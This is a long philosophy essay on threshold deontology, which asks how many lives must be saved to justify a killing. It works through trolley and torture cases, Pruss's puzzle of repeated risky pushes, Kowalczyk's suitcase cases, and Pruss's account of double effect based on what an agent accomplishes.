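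Moral status can come in degrees, while pushing the man off the bridge is either permitted or not, so the verdict still has to flip somewhere. But if the constraint continues to apply past the threshold, as Cook and Johnson believe, the man's complaint hardly changes when a thousandth person is added to those who would be saved. He is owed nearly the same regret and the same amends. It is not so strange that one more life could decide which of two closely matched obligations outweighs the other.

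Cook can't use this answer because, on his version of the theory, letting people die is not wrong just below the threshold but is as wrong as the murder once the number reaches it. A threshold deontologist who wants less to depend on the threshold has to agree with Ross that deaths count against the constraint even below it.

### Putting one more person in danger

Suppose that killing one person is justified only if it saves at least a hundred, and that ninety-nine are on the track. Pushing the man off the bridge would then be wrong. But someone could lead a passer-by onto the track, bringing the number to a hundred, and then push the man. The trolley would stop, and the passer-by would walk away unhurt with the other ninety-nine. It is hard to believe that endangering one person could make it permissible to kill another.

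Alexander's original case, which Cook quotes, involves torture. A terrorist has hidden a bomb and ninety-nine hostages, and the police may torture his innocent mother only if it will save a hundred people. To reach a hundred, they trick a man in a wheelchair into going so close to the bomb that he couldn't escape the blast. Then they torture the mother, and the terrorist reveals where the bomb is. The blast might have injured the man where he was before, so the trick may even have made him safer. Alexander points out that the man might well have agreed to go if asked. But threshold deontologists should not let volunteers create the emergency that justifies torturing someone else, so the police would be permitted to torture the mother if they deceived him, but not if they asked him.

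Cook answers that it was wrong to lure the man. The police used him as a means to torturing someone else, and a hundred lives are only just enough to justify the torture alone. A million lives could justify both the luring and the torture. Cook still accepts that once the man is near the bomb, the police may torture the mother.

A rule against creating the emergency therefore forbids the police to begin, but it doesn't stop their wrongdoing from giving them a permission they lacked before. This is less odd than it sounds, because someone who carelessly knocks a child into a river may then break into a boathouse to get a rope, though he had no right to break in earlier. Unlike him, the police have a motive to create the emergency, because the permission it gives them lets them save the ninety-nine.

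Defenders of a threshold could strengthen the rule by not counting anyone deliberately put in danger to reach it. They would then have to let all hundred people on the track die, even though the push would have been permissible if the passer-by had wandered there by accident. It would be hard to explain to him why being tricked makes his life count for less.

A better way to assess the plan is to compare it with doing nothing. If nobody acts, ninety-nine people die and the passer-by lives. If the agent leads the passer-by onto the track and then pushes the man from the bridge, that man dies and everyone else lives. The plan saves only ninety-nine people, because the passer-by would have lived anyway. It therefore falls short of a hundred, and adding people to the track can never help. This rules out reaching the threshold by endangering others. A stranger who arrives later and finds a hundred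 people on the track may push, because all of them will die if the stranger does nothing.

Cook uses a similar idea for a case in which the number falls. This time the terrorist has a hundred hostages in different places. The police torture his mother, and he tells them where one hostage is. Only ninety-nine are still in danger, so it looks as if the police have to stop, having tortured a woman to save one person. Cook says they should continue, because the torture as a whole will save a hundred. Cook adds that if the terrorist were going to stop talking after fifty, the torture would never have been permissible.

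That answer makes the verdict depend on the past. Imagine that other police officers have captured the mother of another terrorist, who has ninety-nine hostages and has never had more. On this answer, they may not begin to torture her, but the first officers may continue, even if the pain still to come and the number of people it would save are the same in both cases. A threshold deontologist has to say that the hostage who is already free still counts towards the justification. It is not obvious why that hostage should count when the police can no longer do anything for him.

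### Two pushes that save sixty people each

Assessing a whole course of action also creates a problem for a difference threshold. If the threshold is a hundred, it forbids a single push that saves sixty people but allows a plan to make two such pushes, even if they are unrelated and happen on footbridges in different cities.

The straight-line function *s* ≥ *a* + *bk* has the same problem as difference thresholds. One killing has to save *a* + *b* people, and two have to save *a* + 2*b*. Whenever *a* is above zero, the second number is less than twice the first, so two killings that each save too few people can save enough together. With the earlier values of 5,000 for *a* and 500 for *b*, two pushes that save 3,000 people each would be wrong separately but permissible as a pair.

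The two judgments Wonnell used to challenge a fixed ratio lead to the same trouble whatever function we use. His smaller example requires saving ten thousand people to justify killing ten, so killing ten to save seven thousand is wrong. Yet a million such acts would kill ten million people and save seven billion, which his larger example permits. If only the numbers matter, a million wrong acts add up to something permissible. Someone who shares both judgments should probably say that the survival of humanity matters in a way that seven billion separate rescues would not.

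A ratio threshold avoids this particular result. If the ratio is fifty, two pushes that each save fewer than fifty people can't save a hundred between them. A related problem arises when the emergencies are unequal. Suppose one push would save ninety people and the other twenty. Together they save 110, or fifty-five for each man killed, so the pair passes. But the second man dies to save twenty people, and saving ninety on the other track doesn't justify killing him.

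Michael Huemer raises a more general puzzle in *A Paradox for Weak Deontology* (2009). He argues that if it is wrong to harm some people in a certain way to produce a somewhat greater benefit for others, two acts can each be wrong yet permissible in combination. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The biggest problem with deontology*, illustrates the puzzle with two computer programs. One takes a dollar from A and gives two dollars to B, and the other takes a dollar from B and gives two dollars to A. Running either alone seems to be theft, but running both leaves each person a dollar better off. The puzzle is hard to explain away if, as Huemer holds, whether some behaviour is permissible can't depend on whether we count it as one act or two. He thinks consequentialism gives the most natural solution.

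The two pushes are a much weaker case against deontology than the two programs. We accept running both programs because it benefits each person who loses money. The men on the bridges get nothing from each other's deaths, and few people would think that pushing both was permissible if pushing either was wrong. Only the difference threshold implies that it is. The example is therefore a good reason to reject difference thresholds, but not every threshold, and it doesn't show that either push is permissible. It also leaves open the harder problem of combining acts that each carry only a small risk of killing someone.

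### Reasoning past the threshold

A threshold deontologist could avoid the problem of unequal emergencies by requiring each killing to save enough people by itself. Whether they can require this depends on what happens to the constraint once enough lives are at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises the question of whether we should then calculate as consequentialists do, give extra weight to what the agent does, or do something else.

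If consequentialism takes over completely past the threshold, the results are hard to accept. Suppose the threshold is a hundred and a thousand people are on the track. The agent can push the man, which will save them all, or pull a brake, which will stop the trolley after it has killed ten of them. A consequentialist would push, because one death is better than ten. But the brake would save the other 990 anyway, so saving them can't help to justify killing the man. The push would save only ten more people than the brake, and with a threshold of a hundred it would be wrong to kill a man to save ten.

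The verdict therefore depends on how many more people a killing saves than the agent could save without it. This also explains why it is still wrong to push a second bystander when doing so would save only two more people. But the principle has to cover killings that work only in combination. If it takes two men to stop the trolley, the first push saves nobody by itself and the second saves everyone, so we have to assess the pushes together.

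One requirement covers all of these cases. Removing any one or more of the killings from the plan must reduce the number of people it saves by at least a hundred for each killing removed. The table compares this requirement with applying consequentialism once a hundred lives are at stake.

| | Consequentialism takes over | Each killing must save a hundred more |
|---|---|---|
| One push saves 1,000, and a second push saves 2 more | Push both men | Push one man |
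| A push saves all 1,000, and a harmless brake saves 990 | Push | Pull the brake |
| Two pushes together save 150, and one alone saves nobody | Push both men | Push neither |

Alexander's third case is about what the constraint means for each victim. The police are holding the terrorist's innocent brother and sister, and a hundred hostages are in danger. As before, a hundred lives justify torturing one person but not two. The police don't know whether torturing one of the siblings would be enough, so they torture both. Alexander asks whether they have violated the rights of both siblings or only one, and if only one, which.

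Cook agrees that if it took both tortures to make the terrorist talk, both were wrong. If one would have been enough, he thinks the police committed one violation more than was permissible, but that this was an impersonal wrong and not a wrong to either sibling. That avoids having to choose between them, but the constraint is supposed to protect people, and Cook's answer leaves neither sibling able to claim that the extra torture wronged them. It would be better to say that both have a complaint. The police tortured each of them as part of a plan that inflicted more torture than the emergency could justify, and it doesn't matter that the police could permissibly have tortured one of them under a different plan.

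Giving the constraint continuing weight makes the theory more consistent, but also more like a consequentialism that counts a killing by the agent as much worse than a death the agent fails to prevent. If each killing counts as a hundred deaths, an agent who wants the best result will never plan a killing that saves fewer than a hundred more people, so the agent's plan will meet the same requirement. The two views would still differ on cases in which an agent could kill one person now to avoid killing several later, on whether killing is ever optional, and on why killing is wrong.

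All of this assumes that the constraint has a steady weight that we can set against any number of lives. Wonnell doubts that mathematical functions suit our moral judgments, because the judgments are discontinuous. His small and large examples seem to him to be separate moral issues, not two points on a line. Nozick similarly said, in a remark Ellis quotes, that he had not imagined the transition at the threshold as smooth, and he compared it to "catastrophe theory", the mathematics of sudden changes.

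A smooth function can still produce a sudden change in verdict, because an act either saves enough people or doesn't. So a jump from wrong to permissible is no evidence against Zamir and Medina's method. Wonnell's point is more damaging if catastrophes change which considerations apply, as they might if the end of humanity is more than a very large number of deaths. No single rate of lives saved per person killed would then hold across the whole range. But a sudden change in how much the constraint matters would also defeat the best answer to the charge that the threshold is arbitrary. That answer was that the threshold's exact position matters little because the two obligations are almost equally stringent on either side of it.

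## A push that will probably not kill, repeated many times

Someone who would never push a bystander to certain death to save five people might still expose him to a small risk of death to save them. But small risks add up if repeated often enough. In October 2022, Pruss used this fact to pose a puzzle about how many lives must be saved to justify a fatal push.

In one hypothetical case, a trolley is gathering speed as it rolls downhill. At the footbridge it has a 1 per cent chance of killing anyone it hits, but it will certainly kill the five people at the bottom of the hill if it reaches them. Pushing a bystander in front of it will stop it, and he will either die or escape serious injury. Pruss finds it plausible that the push is permissible.

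The same thing then happens repeatedly, each time with five new people on the track and the same bystander on the bridge, until a push kills him. Pruss suggests that his death might persuade the railway company to fix its brakes.

If each push has a 1 per cent chance of killing him, it takes 100 pushes on average to kill him. Every push saves five people, including the last, so the series saves 500 people on average and kills one. The actual number saved could easily be much lower or higher. His chance of surviving *n* pushes is 0.99 to the power *n*, which falls just below a half after 69 pushes, enough to save 345 people. There is about a 10 per cent chance that he dies within the first ten pushes, which would save at most fifty people, and about a 13 per cent chance that he survives 200, which would save at least a thousand.

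Yet it seems wrong to push someone to certain death, even to save 500.

### Five claims that conflict

The puzzle depends on five claims:

1. It is permissible to push the bystander once if the push has a 1 per cent chance of killing him and will certainly save five people.
2. If the first push is permissible, so is each later one.
3. If each push is permissible, it is permissible to keep pushing until he dies.
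4. Pushing until he dies is morally equivalent to a single push that is certain to kill him and save 500 people.
5. It is wrong to push him to certain death to save 500 people.

The first four imply that the fatal push is permissible, so anyone who accepts the fifth has to give up one of the others.

The first is hard to give up. Even if the shove infringes one of the bystander's rights, as Thomson thought, few people would let five others die to spare him a fall that will almost certainly not harm him. The fourth is easier to doubt. Someone who counts the single fatal push as an intentional killing can deny that the series contains one, because the agent hopes each time that the bystander will survive.

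Pruss offers two solutions, both of which require giving up the fifth claim. One is to accept that even a fatal push to save five may be permissible, because the agent intends only for the bystander's body to absorb the trolley's energy. In a 2013 paper, Pruss argued that pushing a bystander who doesn't consent is wrongful lethal endangerment, though not intentional killing, but he now allows that this judgment may have been mistaken. This solves the puzzle, but it means giving up the verdict on saving five, which is much firmer than the verdict on saving 500.

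The other solution is to say that the fatal push is wrong if it saves five but not if it saves 500. A threshold deontologist can say this and, as Pruss points out, so can someone who holds the endangerment view.

This second way out fits the arithmetic well if we judge a push by how many people it saves per expected death. A push that saves five people at a 1 per cent risk of killing one has a ratio of 500 (5 divided by 0.01). A fatal push that saves 500 people has the same ratio, so any threshold for the ratio must permit both or forbid both. A fatal push that saves five has a ratio of only 5. A threshold of 100 would therefore permit the first two pushes and forbid the third. A threshold of 1,000 would forbid all three, and a push to save five would be permitted only if the risk fell to half a per cent.

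Threshold deontologists can use the same calculation to estimate their threshold without consulting their intuitions about mass rescues. If they would accept at most a 5 per cent risk of killing the bystander to save five people, they should accept a fatal push that saves a hundred. We have much more experience of small risks than of runaway trolleys, so our views about risk may be more reliable. But the estimate is correct only if a 1 per cent risk of death is exactly a hundredth as hard to justify as a certain death, and anyone who wants to keep both the first and fifth claims can deny that.

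### When each push is fine but the plan is not

A third response is to give up the claim that a series of pushes must be permissible if each push is. Someone who decides to keep pushing the man until he dies is planning something very close to killing him, while someone who pushes him once and unexpectedly faces the same choice a week later has made no such plan.

This explains why the plan seems worse than any one push, but not when the second person should stop. If each push is permissible when the time comes, they can keep pushing until the bystander is dead without ever doing anything wrong, and the outcome is the same as if they had planned it.

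The response can prevent that only by making some later push wrong, which means giving up the second claim as well. We might limit the total risk that anyone may impose on one person. With a limit of 10 per cent, the agent would have to stop after ten pushes, because an eleventh would raise the total to about 10.5 per cent. But if the man has survived ten pushes, the eleventh still has only a 1 per cent chance of killing him, and five people will die without it.

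Fairness is a better reason to stop. After ten pushes he has borne more than his share of the risk, even if he is unhurt. This reason is strongest when someone else could be pushed next. If he is the only person who ever stands on the bridge, stopping means letting five people die to spare him a risk that was acceptable the day before.

### A different bystander each time

Pruss was at first attracted to a solution based on this kind of fairness. If the agent pushes the same bystander every time, one person unjustly bears a burden that will probably kill him. If the agent pushes a new bystander each time, nobody bears more than a 1 per cent risk, and the pushes seem permissible even though one of them will almost certainly kill somebody. We already accept policies like this. If a city lets its ambulances speed, one will eventually kill a pedestrian, but hardly anyone thinks the city should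 make them obey the speed limit.

Pruss then argued that the solution fails, because pushing a new bystander each time amounts to a lethal lottery. Suppose there are 500 possible bystanders, and the agent pushes them one after another in a random order until one dies. The chance that one of them will die is more than 99 per cent, and each has about a 1 in 500 chance of being that person. The agent could instead draw one of the 500 at random and keep pushing only that person, which would again give each of them about a 1 in 500 chance of dying. If the first lottery is permissible, the second seems to be too. But the second is hardly different from repeatedly pushing whoever happens to be on the bridge, since chance largely determines who that is. So it can't matter much whether the agent pushes one bystander or many.

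The argument is weakest where it moves from the first lottery to the second. Each person's chance of death is the same in both lotteries only until the draw. In the first, the agent never pushes anyone who faces more than a 1 per cent risk of death. In the second, once the agent has drawn a name, one known person is almost certain to die, even though his odds were good before the draw. The lottery argument works only if people's odds before the draw can justify what the agent does to the loser afterwards.

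### Three people in suitcases

Philosophers call an assessment *ex ante* if it is based on people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, and *ex post* if it is based on what actually happens to them. *People in Suitcases* (Kowalczyk 2022) presents a footbridge case in which the two assessments differ. Three people, A, B and C, are in three separate suitcases. Two of the suitcases are on the track in front of a trolley, and the third is on a footbridge above it. Someone has just shuffled the suitcases, so nobody knows who is where. Pushing a lever will topple the suitcase on the bridge, which will stop the trolley but kill the person in that suitcase.

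A, B and C each have a 2/3 chance of dying if the agent does nothing and a 1/3 chance if the agent pushes the lever, so all three would want the agent to push. But the push kills one person to save two, which most deontologists think is wrong when everyone can see who is on the bridge.

Kowalczyk sets out several possible combinations of verdicts. Permissivists, who reject constraints altogether, think the agent should push in both cases. Ex-ante deontologists lift the constraint when the push is in everyone's interest given what people know at the time, while ex-post deontologists keep it.

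| | Nobody knows who is on the bridge | Everybody knows |
|---|---|---|
| Permissivism | Required | Required |
| Ex-ante deontology | Required | Wrong |
| Ex-post deontology | Wrong | Wrong |
| Caspar Hare | Required | Optional |
| Kieran Setiya | Optional | Wrong |

Hare thinks that once we know who the people are, neither set of reasons outweighs the other, because each person's life has its own detailed character and we can't rank these lives on a single scale. Setiya thinks the difficulty arises earlier, because even when nobody knows who is in which suitcase, we have to balance each person's interest in surviving against their autonomy.

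Ex-ante deontology has a good rationale. Nozick based constraints on the fact that each of us has a separate life, so someone sacrificed for others gets nothing in return. In the suitcase case, everyone does get something, at least in advance, because the push halves their risk of death. But this reasoning already applies with two people on the track. With 500 on the track, the push would cut each person's risk from 500/501 to 1/501, which makes the case for it stronger without changing its basis. The rationale therefore doesn't explain why a push might be wrong when it saves five and permissible when it saves 500.

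Defenders of the view also need to say what counts as knowing who is on the bridge. In *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) borrows an example from Hare in which the occupant's ear sticks out of a crack in the suitcase on the bridge. It is hard to believe that the push becomes wrong once enough of the head is visible. Bentham's Bulldog adds a case in which the agent knows which six people are present but not where each one is, and runs up with closed eyes to push whoever is on the bridge. If the six are equally ignorant of their positions, the push improves everyone's odds of survival, but it seems implausible that closing one's eyes could make a killing permissible.

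### Plans that outlast the uncertainty

Kowalczyk's main argument against ex-ante deontology is about choices an agent makes over time. Suppose the lever is rusty, so the agent has to start pushing at noon and keep pushing until the trolley arrives at 13:15. By 13:00, everyone will have peeked out and seen who is where. If the agent stops then, the person on the bridge will suffer a mild trauma from realising how close they came to dying.

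The ex-ante deontologist starts pushing at noon, when the push is in everyone's interest, and stops at 13:00, when it is no longer in the interest of the person on the bridge. The two people on the track die, and the person on the bridge suffers the trauma. If the deontologist had walked away at noon, the same two would have died and the person on the bridge would have been fine. Kowalczyk thinks it is always wrong to follow a course of action that is certain to leave someone worse off than an alternative would, with everything else the same.

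An ex-ante deontologist could avoid this by not starting a push that they foresee having to abandon. Kowalczyk answers with a second case. This time the lever moves easily, and the agent can push at noon or wait until 13:00. Pushing at noon will leave the two survivors with a mild trauma from hearing the dying person scream for an extra hour. But the agent knows that pushing will be wrong once everyone can see who is on the bridge, so if they wait, two people will die. Pushing at noon therefore gives everyone better prospects. Yet a push at 13:00 would have killed the same person and saved the same two without the trauma, so the agent in effect harms two people to avoid finding out who is on the bridge.

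The remaining option is to carry out the plan that was best for everyone when the agent made it, even after learning who will die. Kowalczyk attributes such a view to Thomson's *The Realm of Rights*. Thomson made an exception to the ban on killing when the killing was once to the advantage of everyone in a group and the only change is that we now know which of them will die.

But the distant past then matters too much. Kowalczyk imagines someone who foresaw in 1990 that they would face the footbridge choice in 2020 with A, B and C. Whether the push is permissible in 2020 would depend on whether they had also foreseen who would be on the bridge, which is hard to accept. And if we can go back as far as we like, there may have been a time when almost any push was in everyone's interest, because nobody yet knew who would be in danger and who would be on the bridge.

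The last step of Pruss's lottery argument has the same problem. Pruss notes that it is more or less random who ends up as the bystander. If that randomness could justify what the agent does to him, it would also help to justify a single fatal push to save five, since it is just as random who is on the bridge in that case. Someone who thinks the ordinary push is wrong should therefore say that the bystander's earlier odds do not determine what the agent may do to him now. They can then reject the lottery argument and still distinguish pushing one man a hundred times from pushing a hundred people once each.

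### Refusing to push even when nobody knows

An ex-post deontologist avoids these difficulties by never pushing the lever. In *Should We Wish Well to All?*, Hare (2016) argues against this refusal by breaking the choice into parts. It is fine to do what is best in expectation for one person when nobody else is affected, and a choice about a group may consist of many choices that each concern one person.

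Kowalczyk describes a version with two tracks. A, B and C are in suitcases around the first track, as before. A second trolley is heading for two suitcases of sand on a parallel track, and a third suitcase of sand is on a bridge above that track. The agent has a button for each person, which moves that person to the matching position around the second track. If the agent moves anyone, the suitcase on the second bridge falls and stops the second trolley, whatever is inside. Each button cuts one person's risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3 and makes no difference to the others. Yet once the agent has pressed all three, one person falls and the other two live, which is the same outcome as pushing the lever in the original case.

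Hare concludes that the agent should press all three buttons. Kowalczyk thinks this is too quick, because whether to press A's button may depend on whether the agent will go on to press the others. So Kowalczyk adds a timer, which gives the agent these chances to stop:

- At 12:00, stopping moves nobody, but whoever survives will have a mild trauma.
- At 12:30, stopping moves A, B and C.
- At 13:00, stopping moves A and B.
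- At 13:30, stopping moves only A.
- If the agent never stops the timer, nobody moves.

We can work backwards. At 13:30 the agent should stop, because stopping then helps A and affects nobody else. Knowing this, the agent should stop at 13:00, which also helps B, and by the same reasoning at 12:30, which also helps C. So at noon the agent knows that waiting will lead to moving all three. Ex-post deontologists think moving all three is as bad as pushing the lever, so they have to stop immediately. Two people die, and the survivor has a trauma that doing nothing would have prevented.

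The argument depends on the three buttons being equivalent to the lever, which a deontologist can deny. If the agent happened to press only the buttons of the two people in the trolley's path, a suitcase of sand would stop the second trolley and all three people would live. The agent presses the third button only because nobody knows which two to press. Whoever dies does so because a move that would probably have helped them went wrong, much as a patient might die during an operation, and the others didn't need that person's body to survive. With the lever, the two on the track can live only if the person on the bridge falls onto the track. Someone who objects to using one person's body to save others can therefore move all three at 12:30 and still refuse to push the lever.

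Kowalczyk would probably see this as caring more about causes than about people, since everyone's chances are the same in both cases. But anyone who accepts a constraint against using people already thinks it matters how a death comes about.

The same distinction helps with a case in the *Suitcases* post. Ten patients are in a coma, and nine of them have a fatal disease. A drug will cure the nine but kill the patient without the disease, and the doctor can't tell who that is. The doctor should surely treat all ten, but Bentham's Bulldog argues that ex-post deontologists can't justify this by saying that it is in everyone's interest. They can instead say that the doctor gives each patient the drug for that patient's own sake, and that nobody's death is a means to curing the others.

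One reader of the post replied that it merely restates what deontologists believe, since they have always accepted that respecting a constraint can leave people worse off in expectation. That reply is fair for the original suitcase case, where the constraint at least protects someone from being a means to saving others, but weaker for the timer case, where the agent causes a trauma that benefits nobody.

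Another reply is that the push is not in everyone's interest, because it is certain to kill the person in the suitcase on the bridge. Whether the push improves everyone's prospects then depends on whether we describe people by name or by position. Kowalczyk mentions a puzzle of this sort and suggests using objective chances, not just our ignorance. For example, the agent could commit to pushing before a random mechanism shuffles the suitcases. At that point nobody is the person on the bridge, so the commitment lowers everyone's chance of dying.

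### Certain death for an uncertain rescue

Ten days after the puzzle about repeated pushes, Pruss described a case in which the agent would certainly kill one person for only a chance of saving five. A trolley heading towards five people has a 1/4 chance of getting over a hill in its way. The agent can redirect it onto a flat track, where it will kill one person. If the agent does nothing, 1.25 people will die on average, so redirecting the trolley saves a quarter of a life on average.

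Pruss pairs this with a fire truck on its way to a burning building with five people inside. If the truck arrives in time, the crew has a 1/4 chance of saving them. Someone is asleep on the only road, and stopping to move them would take too long. If the driver brakes, the five die. Driving on kills the sleeper and leaves an expected 3.75 deaths in the fire, for a total of 4.75, so killing the sleeper again saves an expected quarter of a life.

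Pruss thinks the agent should leave the trolley alone and the driver should brake. He calls it "morally obnoxious" to cause a certain death for a very uncertain benefit when the expected values are close. Neither death is a means to the rescue, so someone who accepts double effect has to explain the verdicts by proportionality, which then can't be just a comparison of expected deaths.

The verdicts are convincing, but the example doesn't show that uncertainty is the reason for them. Redirecting the trolley saves 1.25 people on average for each person it kills. Turning a trolley away from five people and onto four has the same ratio with no uncertainty, and many people would hesitate to do that too. A better test would put twenty people beyond the hill. Redirecting would then save five people on average for one certain death, the same ratio as in the ordinary switch case. There would still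 be a 3/4 chance that the trolley would never have reached the twenty, in which case the one person would have died without saving anyone. If that makes redirecting wrong, the uncertainty matters in its own right.

It would also cast doubt on using a single ratio of expected lives saved to expected deaths, the measure that made the risky push for five equivalent to the fatal push for 500. Someone could then accept the first push and reject the second by giving extra weight to the certainty of the death. But in Pruss's hill case the rescue is uncertain, while in the repeated pushes each death is uncertain, so a verdict about one case doesn't automatically apply to the other. And an agent who intends to keep pushing the same man until he dies can't claim much uncertainty about the outcome.

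## Banning intentional killing while letting numbers justify endangerment

The endangerment view, one of Pruss's ways out of the puzzle about repeated pushes, cannot explain why saving more lives changes the verdict on the push if the push is an intentional killing. Most people would say it obviously is. Someone who shoves a man in front of a trolley, knowing that it will crush him, seems to have killed him on purpose.

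### Does the pusher intend the death?

Foot's test gives a reason to doubt that the push is an intentional killing, because the plan would still work if the large man stopped the trolley and then somehow got up and walked away. Double effect therefore seems not to condemn the push and may even seem to excuse it.

Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, which arises whenever an agent needs something that is almost certain to kill a person but doesn't need the death itself. Foot noticed it in her cave case, which Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993) quote in *Quinn on Double Effect*. The trapped explorers can escape the flood by using a stick of dynamite to blow up the man blocking the exit. Foot imagines them pleading that they didn't want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". She thought defenders of double effect would rightly reject this excuse but would find it hard to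 say where to draw the line.

Jonathan Bennett raised the same problem about bombing. Double effect is supposed to condemn a terror bomber, who kills civilians to frighten their government into surrendering. But the bomber only needs the civilians to seem dead until the war ends, and the plan would still have worked if they came back to life afterwards. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, generalizes the problem. Hardly any end strictly requires a death, so if agents intend only what their ends strictly require, they hardly ever intend a death, and double effect would condemn almost nothing.

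One remedy is to broaden the idea of intention, so that anyone who intends something close enough to a death counts as intending the death. McMahan points out that this also rules out acts that proponents of double effect want to allow. Thomas Aquinas, in the passage many cite as the origin of the principle, held that we may kill an attacker if we intend only to save our own lives. Suppose someone's only defence is to fire a flame-thrower at close range. Incapacitating an attacker that way seems at least as close to killing as making civilians look dead is. So on this broader definition the defender presumably intends to kill, just as the bomber does.

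Warren Quinn took the opposite approach, keeping intention narrow and widening the range of acts that are objectionable under double effect. In what he called direct agency, an agent deliberately involves people in something because their involvement is useful, and they come to harm as a result. The terror bomber wants the bombs to hit the civilians, whether or not their deaths help, and the person on the footbridge wants the trolley to hit the man. The push therefore counts as objectionable, as most people think it should, but so do much milder acts. Fischer and colleagues imagine Jack, who is in the library and wants to ask Mary for a date, so he gets rid of Sam by inventing a story about music at the coffeehouse. A drunk driver kills Sam on the way there. Jack deceived Sam and involved him in something that led to his death, but double effect was hardly meant to condemn people like Jack.

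According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on double effect, Quinn held that harming people through direct agency needs more good to justify it than harming them as a side effect. That alone could explain why saving five doesn't justify the push and saving a million does. But Quinn did not propose an absolute ban, so this explanation, like the threshold deontologist's, would let a large enough benefit justify killing someone as a means of saving others.

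According to the Stanford entry, the closeness problem has no clear resolution. Lee (2025), in *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?*, argues that the objection is probably strongest as a dilemma built from two existing versions of it, and that this dilemma is still unsolved. An absolutist who wants numbers to matter on the footbridge needs a solution that is strict enough to stop people from redescribing murders as something else but still leaves the push outside the ban on intentional killing.

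### Killing the first mammal in the zoo

Pruss (2006) offers such a solution in *Plans and their Accomplishment*, an early manuscript of a paper he published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2013. His argument begins with an eccentric magnate who always tells the truth and takes every instruction literally. The magnate will give billions to famine relief, saving a million lives, if someone exactly follows his directions to buy a gun, sneak into his zoo at night and kill the first mammal they see. The first mammal turns out to be the zookeeper. The agent shoots him and, when charged with murder, claims to have intended to kill a mammal, not a human being.

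The reply sounds absurd, and a defender of double effect might say that the agent obviously did intend to kill a human being. Pruss warns that such reactions prove little, because we are more inclined to think an agent intended a harm if we already think the act was wrong. Joshua Knobe's experiments, which the Stanford entry describes, likewise found that people are more likely to say someone brought about a result intentionally when they disapprove of it. Our confidence that the pusher intends the man's death could therefore come partly from our disapproval.

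Pruss uses a test of intention that doesn't depend on how the act strikes us. We intend something only if the hope of bringing it about helps explain what we do. The agent in the zoo knew that the mammal was human, but that doesn't help explain the shooting, because the agent would have shot a zebra for the same reason and in the same way. By this test, the agent didn't intend to kill a human being, so a version of double effect based only on intentions doesn't prohibit the shooting.

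He answers by asking what the agent accomplished. Every action has a plan, which includes the agent's ends and whatever the agent intends to bring about in order to achieve them. The agent accomplishes whatever is part of what actually fulfils the plan, regardless of how the agent thought of it beforehand. In this case the plan included the death of a mammal, and the zookeeper's death fulfilled that part of the plan, so the agent accomplished it.

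Unlike accomplishment, intention depends on how the agent describes things. For example, Marcus kills Cicero to help Tully, whom he believes to be another writer suffering from the competition, but Cicero and Tully are the same man. Marcus intended Cicero's death and not Tully's, yet he accomplished Tully's death, because there was only one death. The killing also fed some worms, but Marcus didn't accomplish that, since his plan would have gone just as well if the worms hadn't eaten the body.

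People can also accomplish things they never had in mind. In another of Pruss's examples, a chief executive tells a subordinate to do whatever it takes to win a contract, and means it. The subordinate wins it by bombing a competitor's offices. The executive planned for some process or other to win the contract, and the bombing was that process, so the executive accomplished a bombing. Similarly, Pruss (2017) argues that someone who rollerblades eight miles has also accomplished rollerblading three miles, several times over, although skating three miles is not exactly a means to skating eight.

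Under the new principle, an act is intrinsically wrong because of an evil it results in if and only if the agent accomplishes that evil. The principle concerns what Pruss calls basic evils, such as death, which are bad in themselves and not just because of what they lead to. No benefit can justify an intrinsically wrong act, so saving a million lives from famine does not change the verdict on the zoo.

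The manuscript leaves proportionality out of the principle for that reason. Costs and benefits can still make an act wrong, but not intrinsically wrong. According to a blogger's summary, *Selective Outline on a PDE Paper* (2022), the published version is more traditional. It keeps the usual conditions, including proportionality and the requirement that the act not be wrong for some other reason, and replaces only the condition that the agent must not intend the evil.

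Pruss makes two adjustments that bring this closer to the ordinary idea of intentional killing. A murderer who shoots and misses has accomplished nobody's death, so Pruss adds that it is wrong to try to do something that would be wrong. Someone can also accomplish a death unknowingly, for instance by gassing a noisy neighbour while believing the noise comes from a rat. Pruss thinks that the act is still wrong, but that the person may not be to blame for the killing. He suggests that we bring something about intentionally if we accomplish it while believing that it might be part of what fulfils our plan. The agent in the zoo therefore kills the zookeeper intentionally, without intending a human death.

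### What the push accomplishes

On the footbridge, the plan succeeds when the man's body absorbs the trolley's energy. The pusher would have accomplished the man's death only if this event and the death were the same, as the mammal's death and the zookeeper's were. Pruss says they are different events, because the collision causes the death and nothing causes itself. The pusher has therefore accomplished only the cause of the death.

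Pruss needs this distinction for bombing as well. A tactical bomber destroys an enemy factory knowing that the explosion will kill people who live nearby, and defenders of double effect usually want to allow this. Bennett had argued that they face a dilemma. If we count events broadly, exploding the bombs and killing the civilians are one event, and the tactical bomber's act is ruled out. If we count them narrowly, with a different event for every description, the terror bomber can always find an innocent event to claim as the one he intended. Pruss counts broadly but insists that an effect is always distinct from its cause. However we describe the explosion, it is the cause of the deaths and therefore a separate event from them.

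Looking at accomplishments therefore closes the loophole in the zoo case but not in the footbridge case, as Pruss recognises. He replies that double effect was meant to show only that a particular evil, here the man's death, does not make an act wrong, and not that the act is right. The push can still be wrong because of something else the pusher accomplishes, which Pruss thinks is the danger to the man's life. Having one's body absorb the energy of a speeding trolley is itself being in grave danger, so the danger is part of carrying out the plan rather than a further result of it.

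In the switch case, by contrast, the passer-by's plan succeeds as soon as the trolley takes the side track. The trolley is dangerous there only because a workman happens to be on the track, and his presence does nothing to fulfil the plan. The passer-by therefore accomplishes only a cause of danger. Together with the zoo case, this makes three different relations between an agent and a death.

| | Switch | Footbridge | Zoo |
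|---|---|---|---|
| What fulfils the plan | The trolley takes the side track | A man's body absorbs the trolley's energy | A mammal dies |
| The victim's danger | Caused | Accomplished | Accomplished |
| The victim's death | Caused | Caused | Accomplished |

This lets a defender of double effect explain why saving five is enough at the switch but not on the footbridge. The death is a side effect in both cases, but the danger is a side effect only at the switch. Pruss holds that a proportionate benefit is enough to justify danger that an act merely causes, but that it is normally wrong to accomplish danger to an innocent person who hasn't consented to it.

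An agent needs a good reason even for danger they cause without intending it. *The badness of non-intentional harming* (Pruss, 2025) describes a driver who switches tracks to arrive three minutes sooner, when there is one stranger on each track. Endangering someone isn't part of the driver's plan, but switching still seems wrong, perhaps because we have a reason not to cause someone's death even when we don't intend it.

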